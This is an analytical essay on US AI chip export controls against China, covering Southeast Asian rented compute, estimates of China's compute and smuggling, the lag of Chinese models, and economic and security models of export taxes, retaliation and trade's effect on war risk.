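Until November 2026, Malaysia and its neighbours were in the position of a country that stays out of the ban, because they could buy Nvidia's best chips and rent them to Chinese companies. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Business Today reported that Thailand's approved foreign investment rose by 64% over the same months and that digital infrastructure made up about two-thirds.

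The rule on rented computing disrupted this business within days. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project in which Aolani, a Singapore company, would have rented computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

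In Indonesia, banks had agreed to lend up to $3.1 billion to the computing company Zankore, but their effort to bring in other lenders stalled, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. On 26 November, shares in the Malaysian company YTL Power fell 10.4% while the wider market rose, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026).

The losses fall mainly on operators with Chinese customers. American cloud companies that qualify for the exemption can still import chips, and they are the main clients of many of Malaysia's data centre builders, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Malaysia could lose fairly little if American companies take the land and electricity that Chinese customers would have used.

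A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of contracted future capacity might never be built, while an official in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre state, expected some delays but no widespread cancellations. Malaysia's trade minister urged operators to go ahead because the restrictions cover only the most advanced American chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Borrowing for data centres in the Asia-Pacific region reached $36.9 billion by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, but nearly all of that period came before the rule.

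The income at stake is much smaller than the total investment. Malaysia has approved about RM385.7 billion (roughly $93 billion) of data-centre and AI investment since 2021. A hypothetical $1 billion data centre might need $700 million of imported servers and $300 million of local construction. If the owner cancels it, Malaysian companies lose $300 million of sales, and the country's income falls by less than that if the builders find other work. Malaysia also loses the wages, taxes and electricity payments the data centre would have brought each year.

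Funke and Wende, Jinji and Ozawa, and Ma and colleagues model trade in goods and technology but not rented computing, so their models could not have predicted this gain for Southeast Asia or its partial reversal.

### Can models from before the AI boom be trusted now?

The models probably still rank the losses correctly, with China losing more than the United States, but the sizes they estimate are much less reliable. Jinji and Ozawa's data are from 2016 and Ma and colleagues' baseline stops in 2019, while Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026 alone. The earlier example, in which China loses 40% of its chips by value, shows how much the size of the loss depends on the share of spending on chips and the elasticity of substitution.

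| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in the cost of using chips | Income loss if chips are 1% of spending | Income loss if chips are 3% of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 11% | 0.10% | 0.31% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.26% | 0.76% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.51% | 1.5% |

The largest loss in the table is 15 times the smallest. Elasticities of 5 or 6 are reasonable for broad categories such as electronics, but Bonnet and colleagues note that advanced chips with few substitutes may have lower elasticities. Spending on AI chips has also grown a lot. Both points suggest that the older models underestimate China's short-run loss from losing access to AI chips, although the loss should shrink as Huawei's chips become better substitutes.

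Ma and colleagues' model understates what a lost AI chip sale costs the United States, because profit in the model is about 16% of sales in electronics, while Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%. But the model can also overstate that cost while chips are scarce, because it leaves out other buyers who are waiting for them.

The most uncertain part of these models is how much trade spreads knowledge. According to Jinji and Ozawa, Góes and Bekkers studied a wider split between Eastern and Western countries and found losses as large as 12% if trade spreads knowledge, but small losses if it doesn't. Ma and colleagues' alternative estimate of the strength of this effect is 0.51 instead of 0.31, so halving trade would cut the flow of knowledge by 30% instead of 19%.

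Both estimates come from trade in all kinds of goods, but knowledge about AI also spreads through published research, free models and distillation, which do not require China to import American chips. If China learns little from the chips themselves, its loss in Ma and colleagues' scenario would be much closer to 0.03% than to 0.39%. But their model leaves out any direct effect of AI chips on the speed of research. If chips do have such an effect, a country without enough of them could fall behind in many industries at once and lose far more than any of these estimates.

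## How far have the controls reduced China's computing power and AI capability?

The controls have probably cut China's computing power a great deal, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three to seven months. It is unclear how much of that lag the controls caused, because until November 2026 Chinese developers could rent many chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. The effect on income is even harder to estimate. A six-month delay in AI might leave China's GDP about half a percent lower, but that estimate depends on a guess about how much AI adds to growth.

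### How much compute does China have?

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This unit measures a chip's usefulness for training better than its usefulness for serving users. For example, the H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 for answering users' questions.

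Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ, at roughly 5%, 10% or 14%, mainly because they count different chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated each source of chips separately. Adding its figures one source at a time reproduces most of the gap between the published estimates. The shares below use the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, 20 million H100-equivalents.

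| What the count includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Also other Chinese companies' chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, counting only the chips in the top row. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to that database three weeks later, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It has also used customs and production records to work out where chips end up, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China and 72% is in the United States. The 10% excludes chips that Chinese companies use abroad, such as those ByteDance rents in Malaysia.

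ChinaTalk's total is uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. But a colleague also arrived at about 2.8 million, using the compute that Chinese models need for training and for serving users, and the two compared results only after they had finished. By October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put the total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

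Cass, the chief economist of the think tank American Compass, credits the controls with a fall in China's share of the world's compute from 33% in October 2022 to 14%, while the American share rose from 51% to 74%. But China's share would probably have fallen to some extent anyway, because American companies have spent far more on AI and China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

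Prices are better evidence, and they show that the controls do restrict what China can buy. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere recently sold for $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Buyers would not pay nearly five times the normal price if chips were easy to get. In earlier smuggling cases, buyers paid perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so the controls seem to have become tighter in practice.

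### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal channels by the end of 2025. Most of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singapore company Megaspeed. This method then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling.

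The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. The analysts' central guess is that about a quarter is, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would mean that smugglers moved 375,000 H100-equivalents, while a rate of 10% would mean 3 million.

For the other method, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, somewhere between about 200 and 12,000. They also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first. Their combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

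Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk included that number in its own total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting dealers. A single new case can also change an estimate, as when ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

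China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Rented chips

Estimates of the share of its compute that China rents abroad range from a fifth to two-fifths, both from ChinaTalk. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 36% of its estimate of China's total compute. It added up known data-centre projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the sum by a guess to account for the ones it had missed. The "two-fifths" it quoted when the November rule came out is apparently this estimate rounded up. About a week later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* replaced it with roughly a fifth, based on a new model of China's compute.

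IFP's figures also imply that about a fifth of the compute is rented, or 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk found about the same amount of rented compute in April, but in a much smaller total. Before the November rule, IFP expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, nearly a third of the total. Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research puts the current share at roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

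No one can check these numbers properly because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates only a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper limit of 9 million.

Rented chips matter more than their share implies because they are often newer than the chips inside China and sit in larger clusters, which developers need for training. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models.

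### Licensed and Chinese-made chips

Estimating what the controls have prevented requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (IFP, October 2025), Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China through export or smuggling. The ratio would fall below 4 if the government let Nvidia sell the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip. If other American companies could also sell comparable chips, China would gain 1.1 times as much compute as the United States in the most extreme scenario.

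That last scenario seems implausible, because Chinese companies would have to spend about as much on chips as American ones. Alibaba's total capital spending was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*, while Nvidia's revenue in roughly the same period was $115.8 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a more modest IFP estimate that China would buy over 2 million chips in a year without restrictions.

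The US government allowed exports of the H200 but not the B30A. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so these chips would have raised IFP's 4.6 million total by nearly a fifth.

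Most of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell never reached mainland China. In July a senior US official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few" to the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026). By November several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, but Beijing had still not approved the stockpile in Hong Kong for import. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips. So for much of 2026, part of China's chip shortage came from its own policy rather than American controls.

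Chinese chipmakers fill only some of the gap. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei will make about 1.6 million AI chips in 2026 and that China's total supply, including about a million chips made overseas, could reach 3.5 million, while demand is far above 5 million. Many of these chips are also weak. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910B as a third of an Nvidia H100 and its 910C as about three-quarters. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

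The limits on chipmaking machines may have reduced China's compute more than the ban on chips has. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller argues that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. He thinks that with more of these machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, Huawei depended until 2024 on a shell company that illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC.

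### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models, the best of which are American. IFP's overall estimate is 6.5 months. These figures exclude the stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap may be wider.

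China is much further behind in computing power than in models. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it takes about three years to grow 16-fold. So China is roughly three years behind in training compute, compared with about half a year in models.

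One explanation is that the controls failed because developers can do without the best chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained a leading model on H20s, which were legal at the time, by using its hardware more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms have made chips less of a chokepoint, and that smuggling weakens the controls further. Chinese developers have become very efficient, but efficiency can't be the whole explanation, because American developers can use the same methods on many more chips. Distillation from American models probably accounts for some of the rest.

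Another possibility is that smuggled and rented chips hid the effect of the controls. They made up just over half of the compute in ChinaTalk's April count. According to Miller, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot most likely trained part of Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips, which Chinese developers can get only by renting or smuggling, in six leading models from four Chinese companies. If DePue is right, these models don't show what Chinese developers can do without restricted chips.

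A third view is that China would have caught up completely if it could have bought chips freely. China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. But following is easier than leading, especially when the follower can learn from the leader's outputs, so a developer that gets within months of the frontier with few chips might not reach it with more.

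The explanation based on leaks has the most direct evidence, because there are signs of which chips developers used. It is also compatible with the third view, since Chinese developers might have been a year behind if there had been no leaks and level if there had been no controls.

The November 2026 rule should help test these explanations. If chips matter little, Chinese models will keep pace after their developers lose rented compute. If leaks hid the effect of the controls, Chinese models will fall further behind, especially those from the companies that rented most. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites Paul Triolo, a consultant, who says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do. DeepSeek, by contrast, is reportedly training its next main model on Huawei chips. If DeepSeek keeps up with the American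 frontier while Moonshot falls behind, that would be good evidence that rented Nvidia chips mattered to Moonshot and that Huawei's chips are a workable substitute.

Whether China would have caught up without the controls is harder to test, because no one can observe a China that had free access to chips. The best available evidence would be the record of individual developers. If those that rented large clusters of chips then moved closer to the American frontier than those that did not, even more chips would probably have helped.

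American developers are also trying to stop distillation. Their efforts could slow Chinese models at the same time as the chip controls, which complicates the test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects chip controls and limits on distillation to affect different stages of development. Developers use other models' outputs mostly in the later stages of training, so less distillation should mean slower updates to existing models. A shortage of chips should mainly delay new flagship models, which need very large training runs.

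### What Chinese developers say about the November rule

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

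Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release, and one source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The missed date is weak evidence either way on whether chips matter, because the rule was less than two weeks old at the end of November and its grace period for existing data centres runs until February.

These companies also have mixed motives. Their executives can blame Washington if they expect a model to disappoint, and may exaggerate what domestic chips can do if they want the Chinese government's favour. Wu, for example, also says that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

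ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would add about six months to the United States' lead if the Commerce Department enforces it. A simple calculation gives a similar figure: if compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, losing a third of it sets a country back by about five months, and losing a fifth sets it back by about three. But these are delays in compute, and so far a three-year gap in compute has produced a gap of only about half a year in models. If that relationship held, the rule would add only about a month to China's lag in models. A developer like Moonshot could be set back much more, because it depends on rented chips far more than China as a whole does.

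### What would a delay cost?

Funke and Wende, Jinji and Ozawa, and Ma and colleagues use economic models to estimate what China loses when it can import fewer goods or less technology, but none of these models starts from a loss of computing power. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies. That figure covers semiconductors in general and doesn't measure the effect of slower AI progress.

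The income China loses from a delay depends on how much AI adds to growth. Suppose AI would raise China's annual growth by one percentage point, and the controls delay this increase by six months. China then loses half a percentage point of growth. Afterwards it grows as fast as it would have without the delay, but it never makes up the loss, so its GDP stays about 0.5% lower. For a $20 trillion economy, roughly China's size, that is $100 billion a year.

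| Delay | AI adds 0.5 points a year | AI adds 1 point a year | AI adds 3 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.12% lower GDP | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 6 months | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 12 months | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |

One percentage point is roughly in line with a published projection. *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a projection that AI will contribute more than 11 trillion yuan to China's GDP by 2035. If that is the yearly contribution by then, and it grows evenly from almost nothing in 2026, it rises by about 1.2 trillion yuan a year, a little under 1% of China's present GDP. The projection may well be too optimistic, in which case a delay would cost less.

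This calculation should use only the delay that the controls caused, which could be much less than six months. If Chinese models would have trailed by four months without the controls and now trail by six, the controls caused two months of delay, and the loss is 0.17% of GDP instead of 0.5%. If China would otherwise have taken the lead, the delay is longer than the current lag.

A delay at the frontier also may not delay the rest of the economy as much. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, founder of the Chinese education company Inspired AI, said the November rule had so far had minimal impact on companies that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. For these companies, a shortage of chips to run existing models would be worse than a delayed flagship model. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service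 in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. Yet media reports around the same time said that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run data centres. If that is still partly true, China could recover some of the lost income by using its chips better.

The loss would be temporary if AI eventually stopped adding to growth. Suppose AI added one percentage point to annual growth for ten years and then nothing. With a six-month delay, China would reach the same level of GDP half a year later and lose nothing after that. Its total loss over the decade would be about 5% of one year's GDP.

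The loss would keep growing, however, if a lack of chips made AI permanently less useful in China rather than just delaying it. If AI added 0.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth instead of 1, GDP would be 0.2% lower after one year and about 2% lower after ten. This is a real possibility if Huawei's output falls as far behind Nvidia's as Epoch AI projects and China cannot import or rent enough chips to make up the difference.

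## How does national security change the calculation?

A policy that lowers a country's income can still raise its welfare if the added security is worth more than the lost income. In the earlier example, withholding a $30,000 chip from China costs Americans about $22,500 if nobody else buys it, or $2,000 if an American customer would pay $28,000. Withholding it still raises American welfare if the chip would have done more damage than that to American security, though that damage is hard to value in dollars.

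### Pricing a rival's military strength

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, model trade in dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government taxes households to pay for its military. Welfare is household consumption plus a term that rises with the ratio of the country's own military strength to its rival's. An exporter that sells useful parts to the rival's military lowers this ratio but has no reason to take that into account.

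Suppose the home country has an annual defence budget of $1 trillion, close to America's. If a trade restriction makes the rival's military equipment 1% more expensive and the rival's budget is fixed, the rival can buy about 1% less. The home country could improve the ratio of its equipment to the rival's by the same amount by spending 1% more on its own military, so the restriction is worth $10 billion a year.

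This gives a rough test for chip controls. By one estimate, China would buy over 2 million AI chips a year without restrictions. If the chips sell for $30,000 each and there are no other buyers, withholding 2 million would cost the United States $45 billion a year, so the controls would have to weaken China's military by at least 4.5% to be worth it. If American customers would pay $28,000 for the same chips, the cost would fall to $4 billion a year, and the controls would have to weaken China's military by only 0.4%.

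### The best export tax when security counts

Alekseev and Lin add two terms to the standard rule for the best export tax, 1 divided by the elasticity of foreign demand. For a single taxed product, and with no other trade taxes, their formula becomes:

**tax ÷ price = (1 + k × m − d) ÷ elasticity**

Here m is the share of export sales that ends up with the foreign military, including through its suppliers, and d is the share that comes back to the home country inside imported goods. A larger d lowers the best tax because domestic buyers pay part of the tax. The third term, k, is the value to the home country of adding one dollar to the foreign military's costs. In the simplest version of the model, k is the home defence budget divided by the foreign one, since an extra dollar of costs is a bigger burden on a smaller budget.

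Alekseev and Lin illustrate this with American chips. They suppose that roughly 20 cents of each dollar of exports to China goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. The table shows the best tax under those assumptions.

| Value of adding $1 to the rival's military costs (k) | Tax as a share of price, elasticity 2 | Tax as a share of price, elasticity 4 |
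| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 45% | 22.5% |
| $1 | 55% | 27.5% |
| $3 | 75% | 37.5% |

The tax is lower in the right-hand column because buyers there can switch more easily to other chips, so a tax raises the military's costs less and loses more sales.

Nvidia already charges foreigners far more than its chips cost to make, so the government would only need to add the difference between Nvidia's markup and the best tax. A single seller that keeps about 75% of the price is acting as if the elasticity were 1.33. At that elasticity, the formula gives a tax of 100% or more, which amounts to a ban, once k is above about $2.17. This threshold assumes that 20 cents of each dollar reaches the Chinese military, a figure chosen for illustration rather than measured. If only 5 cents did, k would have to be above $8.67. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how much of China's AI computing serves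 its military.

Alekseev and Lin point out that even when the best export tax is below 100%, a government that can only choose between a ban and free exports may do better with the ban if that tax is high enough. The United States is roughly in this position, since it can't openly tax exports.

Alekseev and Lin's model may undervalue AI chips because it measures what goes into weapons, and a chip could also matter a great deal by speeding up military research. They rank products by military use, and semiconductors score lower than radio electronics, which they attribute to chips being easy to stockpile and to replace with civilian versions. They acknowledge that Nvidia's AI chips might be a chokepoint for innovation even if they aren't one for producing weapons.

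The security risk of an export also depends on how soon the buyer can put it to military use. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, Britain let its companies sell cotton, jute and steel to Germany at the start of the First World War because it expected the war to end before Germany could turn them into military strength. Chips that run a finished hacking system could help an army within days, while chips used to train a general model might take years to help.

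### What is winning worth?

Alekseev and Lin estimate how much the United States values security by calibrating a larger version of the model to a possible war with China. They assume that the American government already spends the right amount on defence, so that the last tax dollar is worth as much when spent on defence as it would be to households. This assumption lets them infer the value of winning from the defence budget.

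American military spending in 2018 was about 3.3% of GDP, so a 1% increase would have cost 0.033% of GDP. In the model, 1% more strength raises the chance of winning by about 0.125 percentage points when the two sides are evenly matched. A government willing to pay 0.033% of GDP for that must value the difference between certain victory and certain defeat at about 26% of GDP.

The answer is much larger if the country already has a stockpile of weapons. One year's purchases then add little to its total strength, so a government that keeps buying weapons must care more about winning.

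| What counts as American military strength | Its value, % of GDP | Value of winning, % of GDP | Same, after wages and prices adjust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year's spending | 3.3 | 27 | 36 |
| Also the US stockpile | 16.4 | 132 | 179 |
| Also allies' spending and stockpiles | 22.7 | 183 | 249 |

Alekseev and Lin use the last figure, about 2.5 times yearly GDP, as their main estimate. At that value, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth 2.5% of a year's GDP, or $750 billion for a $30 trillion economy. With no stockpiles, the same increase is worth about $110 billion.

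None of these figures can show that the level of defence spending is right, because the method assumes that it is. If lobbying by arms makers doubled the defence budget, the estimated value of winning would roughly double too, even though the danger had not changed. The $10 billion in the earlier example has the same weakness. Analysts can still use such figures to check whether a government is consistent. A government that pays $10 billion for a 1% military advantage through its defence budget should be willing to give up the same amount of income, but no more, to get the same advantage through export controls.

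### How much can trade policy achieve?

In the calibrated model, the best American export taxes on China improve the US military advantage by only 1.7% and raise American welfare by 0.2%. The welfare gain comes from taxing all kinds of exports, includes money collected from Chinese buyers, and assumes China doesn't retaliate. A chip ban collects no money, so its benefit would have to come from security.

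These estimates also assume that China's military budget is a fixed share of household income. If Beijing can raise taxes to protect its military, the American advantage improves by only 0.3%, and Chinese households bear more of the cost. This is a serious problem for chip controls, since China's government could give its military priority for whatever chips the country has.

China's export taxes have more effect than America's when each country acts alone, but when America's allies join in, the American side has three times as much effect as China. Re-routing goods through third countries cuts this effect by more than half. Running down stockpiles doubles the effect of export taxes, because new production then matters more.

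Industrial policy works much better than any of these. Subsidising defence industries at the expense of export industries improves the military advantage by 11%, about five times as much as trade policy, because most defence production is domestic.

In *Power and Resilience*, Kooi (2024) also favours subsidies over trade protection, but for a different reason. In Kooi's model, a country that would suffer less in a conflict can make smaller concessions to avoid one. Companies ignore this benefit when they decide where to build factories, so the government should pay them to build the capacity that would be most valuable in a war. In a simulated war over Taiwan that stops only trade between Taiwan and the United States, semiconductors are the best industry to bring home.

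Kooi's model also gives a security argument for selling to a rival. Trading more freely in peacetime gives the rival more to lose, so a country can gain bargaining power by threatening to cut off trade in a conflict. For AI chips, this requires China to become dependent on Nvidia, which Beijing is trying to prevent.

### Stolen weights

Alekseev and Lin leave the spread of knowledge to future research, but their way of valuing a military advantage also applies to stolen model weights. Suppose a theft costs the United States $1 billion a year in lost rent and makes China's military 1% stronger. By the earlier measure, the security loss is about $10 billion. Even if the theft instead raised American income by $5 billion, as it might under Ruffin and Jones's conditions, it would still lower American welfare.

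A stolen model could have a large military effect even if the thief has few chips, because finding flaws in an enemy's software may not take many. Chip controls therefore protect the developer's sales better than they protect the country from hacking. The theft adds danger only until the rival could have built or obtained a similar model anyway, but that may be long enough to steal secrets or plant malicious software.

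Developers probably spend too little on preventing theft, for the reason Kooi gives about factories. If a security measure costs a developer $500 million and saves it $200 million in expected lost profits, the developer has no commercial reason to pay for it. The country would still gain if the measure also prevented $1 billion of expected military harm. This is a reason for government help or binding security requirements, regardless of how theft would affect income.

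### Retaliation

A rival can respond with export controls of its own. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as retaliation for tighter chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials, and China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.*

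In April 2025, China followed with controls on rare earths, which go into the magnets in cars and fighter jets. The controls were mainly a response to American tariffs, but chip policy soon became part of the dispute. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China stopped rare earth exports entirely in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States then restricted exports of chip-design software and other goods. In June, China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20.

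Retaliation therefore raised the cost of the controls and led the United States to give up some of the security benefit it had sought from them.

Both sides escalated again that autumn and then called a truce. China announced broader rare earth controls in October 2025 but has suspended them until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The suspension of its ban on gallium and the other minerals runs until 27 January. Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales to American military users.

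The effect of China's controls on trade is clearer than their effect on income. After China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, its shipments of the controlled products fell by 43% over the first two months, and shipments of rare earths fell by 78%. But the value of the missing imports is a poor measure of the loss. A factory might use $1 million of a metal each year to make $100 million of parts. If it can find another supplier at triple the price, it loses $2 million a year. If it can't find one and has no stock, it may have to stop making the parts.

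Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations between countries over the past decade have put about $334 billion of international trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. They also find that retaliation adds to trade losses over several months. The income at risk is smaller than the trade at risk.

Studies differ on which side is more vulnerable. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulate a complete break in trade between each pair of 80 economies and find that the United States would lose a smaller share of its economic activity than any partner, including China. Alekseev and Lin find that China's export policy hurts the United States more than US export policy hurts China. These results are compatible, because in a complete break China also loses its American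 customers. However, Bhattathiripad and Veetil divide each economy into only 50 industries, so their model could easily miss a shortage of one metal with no substitute.

Retaliation can change whether a chip control is worthwhile. If withholding chips costs $4 billion a year, the controls have to weaken China's military by 0.4% to justify the cost. If China's response costs another $10 billion, they have to weaken it by 1.4%.

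### Does trade make war less likely?

Alekseev and Lin take the chance of war as given. Others argue that trade between rivals lowers that chance, because both would lose the trade if they fought. If so, a policy that better prepares the United States for war by restricting trade could also make war more likely.

Some of the best evidence that trade reduces the risk of war comes from *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which CSIS describes in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. Using data from 1962 to 2014, Feng and colleagues found that doubling trade between two countries reduced their risk of military conflict by roughly 30%. Countries may trade more because they already get on well, so the researchers studied changes in trade caused by the spread of air freight rather than by politics. Air freight helped some pairs of countries much more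 than others. Lithuania and Iraq are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but under 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route.

If the same relationship holds for small changes, a chip control that cut trade between the United States and China by 5% would raise the risk of conflict by about 3%, for example from 1% a year to 1.03%. The relationship is an average across many pairs of countries, few of which resemble two nuclear powers, and many of the conflicts in such data stop short of war.

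Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, models the United States and China directly. Using 2018 trade data, he estimates that a major war would cost China 7.9% of its consumption and the United States 10%. In a dispute, each government knows its own cost of war better than the other does, and pretends that it is low to get a better deal. Talks can fail as a result. The chance that they succeed is:

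**((China's cost + America's cost) ÷ 16.3)², up to a maximum of 1**

The two costs add up to 17.9, so the model predicts that the countries would always settle. But the United States has more to lose, so on average it would have to make concessions worth 1.1% of its consumption.

Thoenig's approximation implies that if the United States and China stopped trading and each replaced the lost trade with its own products, the cost of war would fall to about 6.5% for the United States and 7.4% for China. The United States would no longer have to make concessions on average, but about 27% of serious disputes would end in war. Chip controls alone would have a much smaller effect, since ending all American exports to China would reduce China's cost of war by only about half a percentage point, and the total would stay above 16.3.

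These numbers are uncertain because Thoenig chose 16.3 to fit the spread of estimated war costs across countries, not from evidence about negotiations, and because the calculation leaves out nuclear weapons and any moral objection to war. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) uses a related model and also finds that decoupling can raise the risk of escalation. Méjean estimates that raising tariffs by 20 percentage points would increase the probability of a US-China war by 2%, according to VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*.

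Not all the evidence shows that trade promotes peace. Thoenig's survey includes studies that found no calming effect and some that found more conflict. It also finds that trade with third countries can make war more likely, because a country with other suppliers has less to lose from fighting one of them. Depending on a rival for supplies also gives that rival leverage, which China used when it imposed export controls on rare earths.

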